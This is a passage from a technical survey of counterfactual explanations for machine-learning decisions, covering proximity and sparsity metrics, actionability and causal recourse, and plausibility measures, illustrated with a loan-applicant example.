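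This is why L1 tends to give sparse answers, but it does not guarantee them. If income and credit score both had a weight of 3, Alice could split the 2 units between them in any proportion without changing the L1 distance. If her income could rise by only 1 unit, the best L1 answer would be 1 unit of income and 1.5 of credit score, which changes two features. The answer also depends on how the bank scales each feature. If the bank divided income by a number half as large, one unit of income would add 1.5 points instead of 3, and the L1 solution would switch to 3 units of credit score. Choosing between the MAD and the range can therefore change which feature the bank tells Alice to work on.

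The example also shows how the choice of distance measure can favour one method before anyone runs the comparison. Each method finds the best solution to its own problem, but the one that minimises L1 wins if the researchers measure proximity with L1 (2 against 2.57), and the one that minimises L2 wins if they measure it with L2 (1.60 against 2).

Brughmans and colleagues found that the ranking of two similar methods depended on how distance was scaled. Both methods return the nearest training example with the other prediction, but the basic version of NICE divides changes by the range, while the What-If Tool divides them by the standard deviation. With a neural network, NICE had the better average rank on range-scaled L1 (5.10 against 5.34), and the What-If Tool had the better one on L1 scaled by the standard deviation (4.96 against 5.37). NICE also leaves out training examples that the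 model gets wrong, but that alone would not explain the reversal.

Across all ten methods, though, the choice of distance measure made little difference to the rankings. The rank correlations between four versions of L1 and L2 ranged from 0.90 to 0.98, where 1 means identical rankings. Their correlations with the ranking by number of changed features ranged from 0.76 to 0.85. These figures probably overstate the agreement, because a method that finds no counterfactual for an input gets the worst rank on every measure.

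### Scores that run in opposite directions

The words "proximity" and "sparsity" suggest that a high score means a close counterfactual with few changes. That is how Mothilal and colleagues define them for DiCE. For k counterfactuals c₁ to cₖ of an input x with d features, their formulas are:

proximity = −(1/k) Σ dist(cᵢ, x)

sparsity = 1 − (total number of changes) / (k × d)

For numerical features, proximity is the negative of the average distance between the counterfactuals and the original input, where distance is the average change across features after dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD). Proximity is therefore never above zero, and values nearer zero are better. For categorical features, proximity is 1 minus the share of features that changed. Sparsity is the share of features that stay the same.

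Many other papers use "proximity" for the distance itself and "sparsity" for the amount that changes, so lower scores are better. If a counterfactual changes one feature out of five, its sparsity is 0.8 by the DiCE formula, 0.2 in *CEL*, which reports the share of features changed, and 1 for Liedeker and colleagues, who count the changed features. A reader who mistook the 0.8 for the share of features changed would conclude that the counterfactual changes four features instead of one.

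The problem has not gone away. Mamun, Soumma and Ghasemzadeh (2026), in *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health*, repeat the DiCE formulas in a review for health researchers. *FCx* (2026) keeps the minus sign for proximity but counts changed features for sparsity, so a good method has a high score on one and a low score on the other. Papers from 2026 include all four possible combinations:

| Work from 2026 | A higher proximity score means | A higher sparsity score means |
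|---|---|---|
| Mamun and colleagues | Closer | Fewer changes |
| *FCx* | Closer | More changes |
| Isa and colleagues | Closer | More changes |
| *Adaptive Group-Based Counterfactual Explanations for Time-Series Rehabilitation Data* | Farther | Fewer changes |
| *CEL* | Farther | More changes |
| Liedeker and colleagues | Farther | More changes |
| Panagiotou and Ntoutsi | Farther | More changes |

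The direction of a sparsity score can be confusing even within one paper. Isa and colleagues write that removing part of their method increases sparsity by 40%, but they mean that the counterfactuals became less sparse.

Two papers can also agree on the direction and still use different formulas. For features scaled from 0 to 1, Isa and colleagues define proximity as 1 minus the L2 distance divided by the square root of the number of features. They describe this as matching DiCE and NICE, but both use forms of L1. Their formula also tends to give high scores when there are many features. With 100 features, moving one across its whole range would still score 0.9. Suffian, Alonso-Moral and Bogliolo (2024), in *Introducing User Feedback-Based Counterfactual Explanations (UFCE)*, call their distance for numerical features Euclidean, but their formula takes the square root of each squared change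 separately, then divides by the MAD and sums the results, which makes it L1.

### How methods limit the number of changes

The simplest way to get a sparse counterfactual is to limit how many features can change. Suffian and colleagues run separate searches that change one, two or three features. The limit is easy to explain to a user, but some inputs may have no counterfactual within it. If none of Alice's features could rise by more than 1.5 units, no single change would get her the loan, since even the largest allowed rise in income would earn her only 4.5 points. She would get it if her credit score also rose by 0.75 units.

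A method can instead penalise L0, the number of changed features. This is the most direct approach, but it does not suit methods that follow gradients. L0 is the same whether Alice's income changes by 0.1 or by 2, and it drops only when the change reaches exactly zero, so it has no slope to follow. Genetic algorithms don't need a slope because they compare whole candidates.

Panagiotou and Ntoutsi use a smooth approximation of the number of changed features. They train one network to move inputs from the undesired class towards the desired one, and another to assign each feature a gate between 0 and 1. The gate sets how much of the proposed change is applied, and a penalty on the sum of the gates pushes them towards zero. When the method explains a new case, it rounds every gate to 0 or 1, so features with a gate of 0 keep exactly their original values. Across six data sets, the method's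 valid counterfactuals changed an average of 29% of the numerical features, compared with 89% for those of the best competing method.

L1 penalties are more common because they work with gradients, but they are less reliable outside simple linear cases. A gradient search moves in small steps and usually leaves small changes in many features instead of reducing those changes to exactly zero. Keane and Smyth (2020), in *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them*, cite tests in which counterfactuals found with the 2017 distance often still changed more than four features.

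Many methods therefore restore some features to their original values after the search. Suppose a search raises Alice's income by 2 units, her credit score by 1 and her education by 0.5. Her total rises by 8.5 points, 2.5 more than she needs. Restoring her education removes 0.5 points and restoring her credit score removes 2, so both can be restored, leaving only the change in income. The procedure requires a surplus. The L2 solution in the table above lies exactly on the decision boundary, so Alice would be denied the loan after undoing any of its three changes.

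DiCE prunes changes by restoring the original value, but only for numerical features and only where the change is below a threshold. Mothilal and colleagues found that this improved sparsity on all four of their data sets. Panagiotou and Ntoutsi object that neither L1 terms nor this kind of pruning leaves a feature exactly unchanged. This is true of L1 terms in practice, but it is too strong for pruning, which does restore the exact value. The weakness of DiCE's version is that it never tries to undo large, unnecessary changes.

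Restoring features can account for much of a method's sparsity. Isa and colleagues guide their search with a lattice, a structure that records which feature values occur together in the training data. Their counterfactuals change 2.37 features on average. That number rose by 40% when they removed the lattice and by 113% when they switched off the step that restores features. This suggests that restoring features contributes more to sparsity than the lattice does, although they attribute the sparsity mainly to the lattice.

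Restoring features one by one may not produce the fewest changes. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* distinguishes a minimal set of changes, where every change is needed, from a set with the fewest changes. If Alice's credit score went up by 1.5 units and her education by 3, she would have exactly the 6 points she needs. Undoing either change would lose her the loan, so the procedure would stop at two changes, even though raising her income by 2 units alone would have been enough.

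### The case for fewer changes

The usual argument for sparsity is that people find short explanations easier to understand, so a counterfactual should change as few features as possible. Brughmans and colleagues trace the idea to psychological research which found that people can process only five to nine pieces of information at once. Keane and Smyth prefer an explanation based on how people learn categories. They cite 1987 experiments in which people learning about unfamiliar items preferred categories that differed in a single feature, unless they knew of connections between the features.

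On this basis, Keane and Smyth define a good counterfactual as one that changes at most two features. In one of their examples, an app predicts that an 80 kg man is over the alcohol limit for driving after he drinks six units in one hour on an empty stomach. A good counterfactual is the same man drinking the same amount over an hour and a half. A bad one changes four features, describing a woman who has eaten a full meal and drunk 6.5 units over three hours.

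There is little evidence for this limit. A memory span of five to nine items would allow more than two changes, and learning a new category is a different task from understanding why a bank refused a loan. Keane and Smyth themselves say that nobody had specifically tested the psychological argument on explanations of AI systems. Liedeker and colleagues have since found that sparsity and other metrics generally correlate only weakly with people's ratings.

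Keane and Smyth also measured how often such good counterfactuals occur in real data. In each of 20 widely used data sets, they compared every case with every case from a different class. The share of pairs that differed in at most two features rounded to 0% in 17 of the data sets, and was 0.3% in two others and 1.5% in the data on blood alcohol. They concluded that good counterfactuals are rare.

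These percentages make good counterfactuals look rarer than they are, for two reasons. First, Keane and Smyth treated any difference between two numbers as a mismatch, so incomes of $40,000 and $40,001 would not match. They note that a 1% tolerance helps, although the share of good pairs typically stays very low. Second, the share of pairs is misleading because a person needs only one good counterfactual. The blood-alcohol data contain 9,291 cases and about 19 million pairs, so 1.5% of the pairs gives an average of roughly 60 good counterfactuals per case, although some cases may have many and others none.

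The share of cases with at least one good counterfactual is more informative, and it averaged about 11% across five data sets with a tolerance of 1–2%. To raise it, Keane and Smyth look for a similar case that already has a good counterfactual, and change the one or two features that differ between those two in the new case. If the prediction doesn't change, they try values for those features from other cases in the desired class. The first step raised the average share from 11% to just over 40%, and the second raised it to just under 94%. The shortage therefore mainly affects methods that return real examples, since methods that build new ones can often stay within two changes.

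The 94% may not carry over to other settings. Brughmans and colleagues wrote their own version of the method and ran it on their 40 data sets, where it found counterfactuals for 63% of inputs with a neural network and 48% with a random forest. This does not contradict the earlier result, because the data and models were different, but it shows that a limit of two changes can leave many people without an explanation.

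A more basic objection to counting changes is that one huge change may be worse than three small ones. In the linear example, Alice could get her loan by raising her education by 6 units, or by raising her income, credit score and education by 1 unit each. The first option is sparser, but its L1 distance is twice as large. If a unit of education were two years of study, she would need another 12 years. Suffian and colleagues prefer counterfactuals that change few features even if the total effort is greater, because people can reasonably work on only a few things at a time. That is a sensible reason to keep the list short, but not to ignore the size of the changes. Given both the count and the distance, Alice could see that her options are one very large change or three modest ones, though not which of them she could actually make.

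## Actionability and what a person can change

Actionability is the criterion that the person concerned could make the suggested change. It depends on their circumstances as well as on the features, so it is harder to put into a formula than distance or sparsity.

### Immutable, mutable and actionable features

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, sort features into three groups. Immutable features, such as race or place of birth, cannot change. Mutable but non-actionable features, such as a credit score, change only as a result of something else. A person can't set their credit score, but it may go up if they earn or save more. Actionable features, such as savings, are ones a person can change directly.

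The middle group, features that can change but that a person can't act on directly, is needed only when features affect one another. Otherwise, a feature could change only if someone acted on it, and two groups would be enough. A method should not tell Alice to raise her credit score, but it should count any rise that follows from something else she does. For immutable features, the method must also rule out actions on anything that would alter them.

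Some features, such as age, are hard to classify. Age changes without any action, and only upwards. Verma and colleagues list it as mutable. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018) hold it fixed in the credit-scoring experiments in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*. Karimi and colleagues treat it as an actionable feature that can only increase. The choice affects the advice people get. In Karimi and colleagues' test on German credit data, the model classified a 32-year-old man as a risky customer. The nearest counterfactual was the same man at 38, so the advice would have been to wait six years.

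Ustun and colleagues call features such as education conditionally immutable, since a person can gain a PhD but can't lose one. Earning a degree also takes years, and Verma and colleagues point out that the person gets older in the meantime. Alice therefore can't reach a counterfactual that gives her a master's degree at her present age. If the model also penalises age, she might still be refused after earning the degree.

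Marital status can change in either direction, but Ustun and colleagues list it among the features that should not count as actionable. A loan applicant could marry, but a bank should presumably not ask her to. Excluding marital status is a judgement about what advice is acceptable, which cannot be derived from data.

A single label per feature is sometimes too crude, because what a person can do may depend on another feature or on the order of the steps. Karimi and colleagues give an example of each: a person who cannot apply for credit while on a temporary visa, and a patient who can have heart surgery only after medication has brought their blood pressure under control. The table of methods in their recourse survey has separate columns for restrictions that always apply and restrictions that depend on other values.

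### Restricting the search

The simplest way to encode actionability is to search only among inputs that the person could reach. In the linear example, Alice's total was 6 points too low, and each unit of income earned her 3 points, each unit of credit score 2, and each unit of education 1. Her nearest counterfactual by L1 distance was 2 more units of income. If she can't raise her income, the nearest is 3 more units of credit score. But a credit score isn't directly actionable, so a careful search would exclude it too and return 6 more units of education. If her education can rise by at most 4 units, no actionable counterfactual exists.

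Each restriction on the allowed changes leaves fewer counterfactuals to choose from, so the nearest one is either as far away as before or farther. A method limited to changes people can make will therefore often get a worse proximity score than one without that limit.

Methods can also limit the direction and range of a change. They might allow education only to increase, or keep the number of credit cards a whole number. Suffian and colleagues let users choose which features may change and by how much. Other methods allow a wide range of changes but penalize each one according to its difficulty, so that the search favors easier changes.

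Excluding immutable features can remove a counterfactual that someone needs to contest a decision, such as the law-school one that changed a student's race. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) warn that an explanation showing only what is easiest to change might conceal that a decision depended largely on race. It could also mislead applicants into thinking that the outcome was under their control.

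### Recourse in linear models

Ustun and colleagues wrote what became the standard treatment of actionability. They study linear classifiers, such as the bank's model in Alice's example, and look for the cheapest action that changes the decision:

minimise cost(a; x) over a, subject to f(x + a) = +1 and a ∈ A(x)

The action a lists one change for each feature, with zero for features that stay the same. The desired prediction is +1, and A(x) is the set of actions open to a person with features x. This set is the main difference from the 2017 formula, because it limits each person to changes they could make. For Alice, the first constraint requires 3a + 2b + c to be at least 6, where a, b and c are again her changes in income, credit score and education. The second might require a to be zero and c to be between 0 and 4.

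They turn this into an integer program, in which each actionable feature can take only values on a grid. They calculate the cost of each value in advance, and a solver then chooses one value per feature. In their experiments, the solver took less than a tenth of a second to find the lowest-cost action on the grid or prove that no permitted action worked. Most methods can't provide such a proof. If a gradient search finds nothing for Alice, she may have no way to get the loan, or the search may have missed one.

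A linear model that uses only actionable features, and does not give everyone the same prediction, offers recourse to everyone. If the model also uses an immutable feature, whether everyone has recourse depends on how far the other features can change. If a person's education could rise without limit, education alone would always be enough, but that guarantee would have little practical use. Ustun and colleagues note that a model could require someone to raise their income from $50,000 to $1 million. They recommend setting generous limits, to avoid declaring recourse impossible too readily, and using the cost function to identify extreme demands.

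"Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification" measures cost in percentiles of the population. For auditing a model, it uses the largest percentile shift in any one feature. A cost of 0.25 means the person must move at least one feature by 25 percentiles, whichever action they choose. For advice to individuals, it uses a logarithmic version that assigns higher costs to changes near the top of the range. Moving from the 90th to the 95th percentile of income has about 6.6 times the cost of moving from the 50th to the 55th. By default, both versions treat a one-percentile shift as equally difficult in every feature, although an expert can adjust this.

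The advice is a flipset, a list of alternative sets of changes that would each reverse the decision. The solver finds the easiest action, excludes that combination of features, and searches again. One person in the credit data could get approval by raising their most recent payment from $0 to $790, or by paying $515 and having two months with a zero balance in the last six instead of one.

The audits showed that ordinary modelling choices can affect recourse:

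- In data on 30,000 credit-card customers, Ustun and colleagues varied a penalty that makes a model use fewer features. It hardly affected accuracy, but with a small penalty everyone had recourse, and with larger ones some people had none. The median cost for those who still had recourse rose from 0.20 to 0.39. The cause was an immutable feature recording whether a person had ever defaulted on a loan. Replacing it with a feature for recent defaults would restore recourse.
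- In a second data set, they trained one model on everyone and another without people under 35. Among young adults, the median cost of recourse was 0.14 with the first model and 0.66 with the second.
- In the German credit data, they left gender out of the model. The cost of recourse still differed between men and women with similar predicted risk.

These results depend on which features count as actionable. In the second experiment, all features except age and number of dependents were actionable, even the number of past late payments. One flipset for a 28-year-old includes reducing the number of payments 30–59 days late from one to zero. A person cannot undo a late payment, though it may eventually stop counting. The same flipset includes increasing the number of payments 60–89 days late from zero to one, which is possible but bad advice. The solver can prove that an action satisfies the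 constraints, but a person has to choose constraints that rule out changes like these.

### Actions have side effects

The expression x + a assumes that everything Alice doesn't deliberately change stays the same. Karimi and colleagues argue that this makes counterfactuals unreliable as advice. A counterfactual describes an end state, but acting on one feature to reach it can change others, so a person can't work out what to do just from the differences between x and x′.

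To see this in the linear example, suppose that each extra unit of income also raises Alice's credit score by 0.5 units, because she can pay her bills on time. If her income rises by a units, she gains 3a points directly and 2 × 0.5a points through her credit score:

3a + a = 6

She therefore needs only 1.5 more units of income, not the 2 given in the counterfactual. Her credit score rises by 0.75 units without further action.

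| | Counterfactual that ignores side effects | Action that includes them |
|---|---|---|
| What Alice is told to do | Raise income by 2 | Raise income by 1.5 |
| Expected change in income, credit score and education | 2, 0, 0 | 1.5, 0.75, 0 |
| Features she acts on | 1 | 1 |
| Features that differ at the end | 1 | 2 |
| Size of the action | 2 | 1.5 |
| L1 distance between start and end | 2 | 2.25 |

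The usual metrics compare the original input with the final one, so they would rate the second recommendation as less sparse and farther away, although it requires less of Alice. Sparsity of action differs from sparsity of state, and a comparison that reports only sparsity of state can penalise a method for taking helpful side effects into account.

Karimi and colleagues give a similar example. Applicants get a loan if their salary plus five times their bank balance reaches $225,000. An applicant who earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank falls $25,000 short. The nearest counterfactual adds $5,000 to the balance, and another raises the salary to $100,000. But if people save 30% of their salary, a $10,000 raise also adds $3,000 to the balance, which makes up the shortfall (10,000 + 5 × 3,000 = 25,000).

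They calculate the effect of an action in three steps:

1. **Abduction** works out what is particular to this person. Saving 30% of $75,000 would give a balance of $22,500, so the remaining $2,500 must come from something else.
2. **Action** sets the salary to $85,000.
3. **Prediction** recalculates everything that depends on salary. The balance becomes 30% of $85,000 plus the same $2,500, which is $28,000.

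The method then searches for the action that takes the least effort and whose predicted result gets the desired decision. For the 32-year-old in the German data, it recommended waiting one year and borrowing $800 less. As a side effect, the repayment period would fall from 24 months to 22. By Karimi and colleagues' measure, this took 42% less effort than waiting six years. Across 50 people, actions taken directly from counterfactuals required an average of 39% more effort than the causal ones with logistic regression and 65% more with a decision tree. These reductions in effort depend on the causal model being right, and Karimi and colleagues had estimated its equations by fitting straight lines to the data.

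Side effects can also make an action fail. Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, describe a lender that approves a loan if income exceeds spending by at least 1 unit. An applicant with an income of 1 and spending of 0.5 would need 0.5 more income if spending stayed the same. But if people spend half of any extra income, a raise of 0.5 increases the gap by only 0.25, so the applicant needs a raise of 1. If people spend all of it, no raise is enough.

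Karimi and colleagues show that, in general, making the listed changes leads to the counterfactual only if the features a person changes don't affect any others. Otherwise the person would have to hold those other features constant, which may be difficult or impossible. Wachter and colleagues had anticipated part of this problem when they suggested calculating changes in income and career together to keep the counterfactual realistic.

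A causal method must also distinguish actions that add to existing causal effects from actions that cancel them. Someone who borrows money from their family to increase their bank balance can still save part of their salary, so the loan adds to the usual effect of salary on the balance. But a farmer who builds a climate-controlled greenhouse cancels the usual effect of altitude on temperature.

### Working with partial causal knowledge

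A bank rarely knows how its applicants' features affect one another. Karimi and colleagues accept this as the main limitation of their causal method, but point out that ignoring side effects is also a causal assumption, because it treats the features as independent or assumes that people can hold them constant without effort. Their argument shows that non-causal methods make assumptions too, but it doesn't give the bank a reliable causal model.

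*Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2020) proves that if an action affects other features, recourse can in general be guaranteed only with the true causal equations. More data may not help, because even a randomised experiment can't fully identify these equations. It can show how an action affects a group on average, but nobody can observe the same person both taking the action and not taking it. Two sets of equations can therefore agree on every measurable result and still predict different outcomes for the same person.

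Two methods for recommending actions need the causal graph but not the equations. The first assumes that each feature is a function of its causes plus normally distributed noise. It averages over many functions that fit the data, and recommends an action only if the expected score clears the cut-off by a margin that grows with the uncertainty. The second makes no assumption about the form of the equations. It estimates the average effect of an action on people similar to the applicant, so its advice is less tailored to the individual.

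Even the causal graph may be uncertain. In *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity*, Li, Sinnott and colleagues (2026) consider a mortgage applicant in a case where the data can't show whether savings reduce debt or debt prevents saving. The action that takes the least effort under each assumption fails under the other. An action that sets both savings and debt takes somewhat more effort but works in either case.

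These methods start from a partial graph in which the direction of some arrows is unknown. They list every complete graph that fits and look for one action that works under all of them, or under a chosen share. Requiring success under all of them can leave people with no recommendation. In a simulation with 20 features and 1,000 people, relaxing this requirement increased the number who received a recommendation from 341 to 436. But the number whose recommendation worked fell from 251 to 184, so the success rate fell from 74% to 42%. The stricter rule was better for applicants here, although counting only how many people received a recommendation would have favoured the looser one.

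Plečko and colleagues add another source of uncertainty, which is that a person's circumstances may change between attempts. A student who fails an exam, goes to office hours and retakes it will have the same ability, but may have slept better or worse. Earlier causal methods assume that such hidden circumstances stay fixed. Plečko and colleagues allow them to change partly, and show how to estimate the effect of an action from records of the same people before and after it. A lender might have such records for people who applied twice.

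*The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) also models how an action can affect the outcome being predicted, as when a higher income makes someone more likely to repay. It still assumes a known causal model and leaves uncertainty about the causal graph to future work.

### Assumptions about the applicant's life

Causal methods only partly connect a change in the data to a decision in someone's life. Barocas and colleagues identify four assumptions that make counterfactuals look more useful than they may be. They apply the same criticism to the "principal reasons" that US lenders must give when refusing credit.

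A change in a feature does not always correspond to one clear action. "Increase your income" could mean finding a new job, asking for a raise or working more hours. If the model also uses length of employment, a new job resets that feature, and the applicant may be refused despite earning enough. Someone who waits for a raise gains on both features and may need less extra income than the explanation stated.

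A scale for comparing features that is derived from training data doesn't measure how difficult each change would be for the applicant. Under one lender's data, $5,000 of income may be equivalent to a year of employment, while under a competitor's the figure is $10,000. Barocas and colleagues argue that the natural measure is the money, effort or time a change actually takes. This objection also applies to the percentile costs used by Ustun and colleagues.

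The changes an applicant makes to get a loan can also affect the rest of their life. An explanation might recommend staying in the same job when the applicant wants to move to one with better health insurance. A higher income has benefits beyond the loan, so it may be worth pursuing even if another change would be easier.

Counterfactual advice to a loan applicant assumes that the model is stable, monotonic and limited to two outcomes. But the bank may change its model before the applicant reapplies. In a monotonic model, moving further in the recommended direction never hurts the applicant's chances. A model that isn't monotonic might favour people with two to four years in a job over those with five or more, so an applicant advised to stay in a job longer could wait too long. Real lenders set an interest rate as well as approving or rejecting a loan, so advice that leads to an expensive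 loan may not help someone who would accept only a cheap one.

Time complicates the first two assumptions. Suppose an applicant could get credit with either $5,000 more income or six more months in their current job. If the raise would take six months of gruelling work, waiting is clearly better. If the applicant needs the money now and can find a better-paid job immediately, income may be the right feature to mention. The best advice differs between these cases even though the two counterfactuals are the same.

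A short explanation can also mislead by leaving out features that matter. An applicant who is told to earn more and reduce her debt, but not that length of employment counts, might change jobs and be refused again. Ustun and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in flipsets. They suggest adding a list of features that must not change, or recommending slightly larger changes as a buffer. But listing more features makes the explanation longer and discloses more of the model.

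Lenders could tailor their advice better if they knew about an applicant's health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues see a paradox in this, because an explanation meant to support people's autonomy would require invading their privacy. Letting the lender choose which changes to recommend is also risky, because it might choose those that lead to the interest rate most profitable for itself.

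The gap may be largest when the model lacks important facts about the user. *Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Should be Human-Centered and Temporally Coherent* (2025) cites evidence that counterfactuals may offer little benefit in such cases over reason codes, which are short standard reasons for a decision. It calls for designing recourse with the people who will use it.

### How papers score actionability

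*From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (Budde, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) lets each user set two kinds of restriction. Hard constraints exclude features that the user can't change, even if most people could. Soft constraints rank or score the other features by how hard the user finds them to change. The method turns these answers into weights and multiplies the cost of each change by its weight. For instance, if Alice could change only her income and education, the method would normally recommend raising her income by 2 units. If she rated a unit of income as more than three times as hard as a unit of education, it would recommend raising her education by 6 units instead.

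Papers use the word "actionability" for several different measurements, and even the more detailed ones give the same score to very different demands:

| Metric | Calculation | Recommendations that can get the same score |
|---|---|---|
| Actionability, in Suffian and colleagues | Share of the changes that are on the user's list of features | A $1,000 raise and a $10,000 raise, if both are within the user's limits |
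| Feasibility, in Suffian and colleagues | Yes if the counterfactual is valid, plausible and actionable; otherwise no | A change that takes a week and one that takes three years |
| Feasibility of recourse, in Ustun and colleagues | Share of refused people who have at least one permitted action | One drastic option and several easy ones |
| Maximum percentile shift, in Ustun and colleagues | Largest shift in any feature, in percentiles of the population | A 20-percentile rise in income for someone with a job offer and for someone caring for a relative |
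| Hard actions probability, in Budde and colleagues | Share of users advised to change at least one of the features they find hardest | A small change and a large change in such a feature |

Averaging can make the first metric misleading. If Alice's list contains income and education, a counterfactual that changes her income and makes her younger has an actionability of 50%, but she can't use it. A method that searches only within the list also scores 100% automatically, so its score confirms only that the software applied the constraint. For this reason, Budde and colleagues don't report a metric for hard constraints.

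The number of people who still have an option once the constraints apply matters more. Budde and colleagues tested this on simulated loan data with four features that people can generally change: income, savings, loan duration and loan amount. They then let each person change only some of these, chosen at random. The "oracle" in their comparison uses the true causal equations and allows only plausible results. Their own method, iCARMA, uses a trained network that can trade some plausibility for validity.

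| Features each person can change | Oracle: validity | iCARMA: validity | iCARMA: plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96% | 99.9% | 89% |
| 3 | 80% | 99.5% | 69% |
| 2 | 54% | 99% | 48% |
| 1 | 22% | 84% | 26% |

With one actionable feature, even the oracle, a method with perfect causal knowledge, found an acceptable recommendation for fewer than a quarter of the applicants. iCARMA found a valid one for most of them, but usually by recommending a profile less likely than their original one. The average cost rose only slightly, from 0.057 to 0.077 for the oracle, but this average leaves out everyone without a valid recommendation.

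These preferences were simulated, so the results show what effect such constraints would have but not how common they are. Budde and colleagues also assume that users know their limits in advance and report them truthfully. Barocas and colleagues doubt that people can always state every constraint that would affect them. Even so, asking applicants what they can change is much less intrusive than collecting data on their private lives.

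Another approach infers the difficulty of a change from behaviour. In *Follow the Herd*, Madaan and Bedathur (2026) replace hand-written cost functions with a model of how past users' features changed over time. They treat common paths as easy and search for a likely one that ends in the desired outcome. In their experiments, the resulting actions had lower costs than those from existing methods. Records of real changes are better evidence of difficulty than percentiles, which show only how people differ at one moment. These records can also show how long a change usually takes. But a path may be common because many people had the money or time to follow it, and an applicant without either would still find it hard.

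Ignoring differences in what individuals can change can also distort comparisons between groups. When Budde and colleagues included individual constraints, they found disparities between demographic groups in the cost and plausibility of recourse that an analysis with the same constraints for everyone could miss. For example, two groups may appear to need equally large raises, even though far more people in one group have no way to get a raise.

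## Plausibility, diversity and robustness, and conflicts among the criteria

Even if a person could make every change in a counterfactual, the result may be a combination of features that no real person has. The remaining criteria are plausibility (whether a counterfactual resembles real cases), diversity (whether several counterfactuals offer a real choice), and robustness (whether a counterfactual still works when circumstances vary). Counterfactuals that meet these criteria are usually farther from the original input, so the criteria conflict with proximity.

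### Why the nearest counterfactual may be unrealistic

A search that only minimises distance can end in a region with no training data, since the model makes predictions there too. Van Looveren and Klaise (2019), in *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*, give the example of a house that a model values at less than £500,000. Adding bedrooms alone raises the prediction above that amount. The altered house is still fairly close to the data as a whole, because only one feature has changed. But its floor area is typical of cheaper houses, so it doesn't resemble houses worth more than £500,000. A counterfactual can therefore be plausible for the data set as a whole but implausible for the desired class.

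Implausible counterfactuals can lead to bad advice. Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019), in *FACE*, give the example of a life-insurance applicant with a severe disability who is told to do more sport. They also point out that models tend to be less reliable where data are sparse, especially near the decision boundary. An applicant who acts on a counterfactual from such a region might get a loan and then default on it.

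### Metrics for plausibility

The simplest metric is the mean distance from the counterfactual x′ to its k nearest training points:

(1/k) Σ d(x′, xᵢ)

This can mislead when some parts of the data are denser than others. Suppose five applicants earn $40,000 to $44,000 in steps of $1,000, and five more earn $100,000 to $140,000 in steps of $10,000. With k = 2, counterfactual incomes of $48,500 and $115,000 both have a mean distance of $5,000, even though $48,500 is well outside the closely spaced group and $115,000 is between two members of the widely spaced one.

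The **local outlier factor** corrects for this. It divides the average density of the data around the counterfactual's nearest neighbours by the density around the counterfactual itself. A value near 1 is normal, and a much higher one indicates an outlier. In the example, it is 3.3 for $48,500 and 0.8 for $115,000. It can still fail to flag a counterfactual that lands among a group of faulty records, because that counterfactual has plenty of close neighbours. Neither metric takes the neighbours' class into account unless the researchers use only training points from the desired class.

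**Reconstruction error** uses an autoencoder (AE), which compresses an input and then rebuilds it. The network learns to rebuild inputs like those in its training data, so a large error suggests an unusual input:

‖x′ − AE(x′)‖²

Reconstruction error is the sum of the squared differences between the counterfactual and the autoencoder's rebuilt version of it. An autoencoder trained on all classes can accurately rebuild a counterfactual even when it looks like the wrong class. Van Looveren and Klaise show an image of a handwritten 5 that a search altered until the model classified it as a 3. The search penalised reconstruction error, but the altered image still looked like a 5, and the autoencoder rebuilt it as one.

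They therefore proposed two metrics, IM1 and IM2, that use separate autoencoders for each class:

IM1 = ‖x′ − AE_new(x′)‖² / (‖x′ − AE_old(x′)‖² + ε)

IM2 = ‖AE_new(x′) − AE_all(x′)‖² / (‖x′‖₁ + ε)

AE_new is trained on the desired class, AE_old on the original class and AE_all on every class. ‖x′‖₁ is the sum of the absolute feature values, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. IM1 is low when the autoencoder for the desired class rebuilds the counterfactual better than the one for the original class. IM2 is low when the autoencoders for the desired class and for all classes produce similar reconstructions of it. The false 3 had an IM1 of 1.81 and an IM2 of 0.15. A counterfactual 6 that did look like a 6 scored 1.04 and 0.12. Its IM1 was still above 1, so the autoencoder trained on 5s rebuilt it slightly better than the one trained on 6s.

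Both formulas can misjudge plausibility. IM1 is a ratio, so it ignores how large the errors are. A counterfactual unlike either class, with errors of 8 and 10, scores 0.8, while one that both autoencoders rebuild almost perfectly, with errors of 0.1 each, gets a worse score of 1. IM2 compares two rebuilt versions of the counterfactual with each other but never with the counterfactual itself, so it is zero if both autoencoders turn a meaningless image into the same clean digit.

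IM1 and IM2 can also disagree. *DA-DGCEx* (2021) compares counterfactuals from a new method with those from Van Looveren and Klaise's method. In two examples, the older method's counterfactuals looked less realistic and had a higher IM2, but their IM1 was much lower. The judgement of realism comes from the paper proposing the newer method, but the scores disagree regardless of it. The definition of IM2 also varies. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) defines it with the autoencoder for the originally predicted class instead of the desired one, so a counterfactual that still looks like the original class could get a low score.

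Another option is a yes-or-no test. *P²CE* (De Oliveira, Valdrighi and Raimundo, 2026) uses an isolation forest, a set of decision trees that repeatedly split the data into smaller groups and isolate unusual points after only a few splits. The test also works when some feature values are undecided, so a search can abandon a combination as soon as no remaining choice would make it realistic. The result depends on the researchers' cut-off for "unusual".

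### Following a path through real cases

A realistic end point may still be hard to reach. Poyiadzi and colleagues compare two counterfactuals that are both in dense regions of the data. They prefer the more distant one because a continuous band of real cases connects it to the original input, whereas the closer one lies across a gap. Their method, FACE, searches for such connections in four steps:

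1. It treats each training example as a node in a network and links examples that are close to each other.
2. It gives each link a cost, which is its length multiplied by a weight that rises as the data become sparser. In their experiments, the weight is the negative logarithm of the estimated density halfway along the link.
3. It selects as possible end points the examples that the model assigns to the desired class with enough confidence and that lie in dense enough regions.
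4. It finds the cheapest path from the original input to any of these end points, using Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths.

Suppose a direct route has length 4 and crosses a region of density 0.05, while a detour has length 6 and stays where the density is 0.5. The direct route's weighted length is 4 × 3.0 = 12, and the detour's is 6 × 0.69 = 4.2, so FACE selects the detour. Users can also delete links that represent impossible changes, such as becoming younger.

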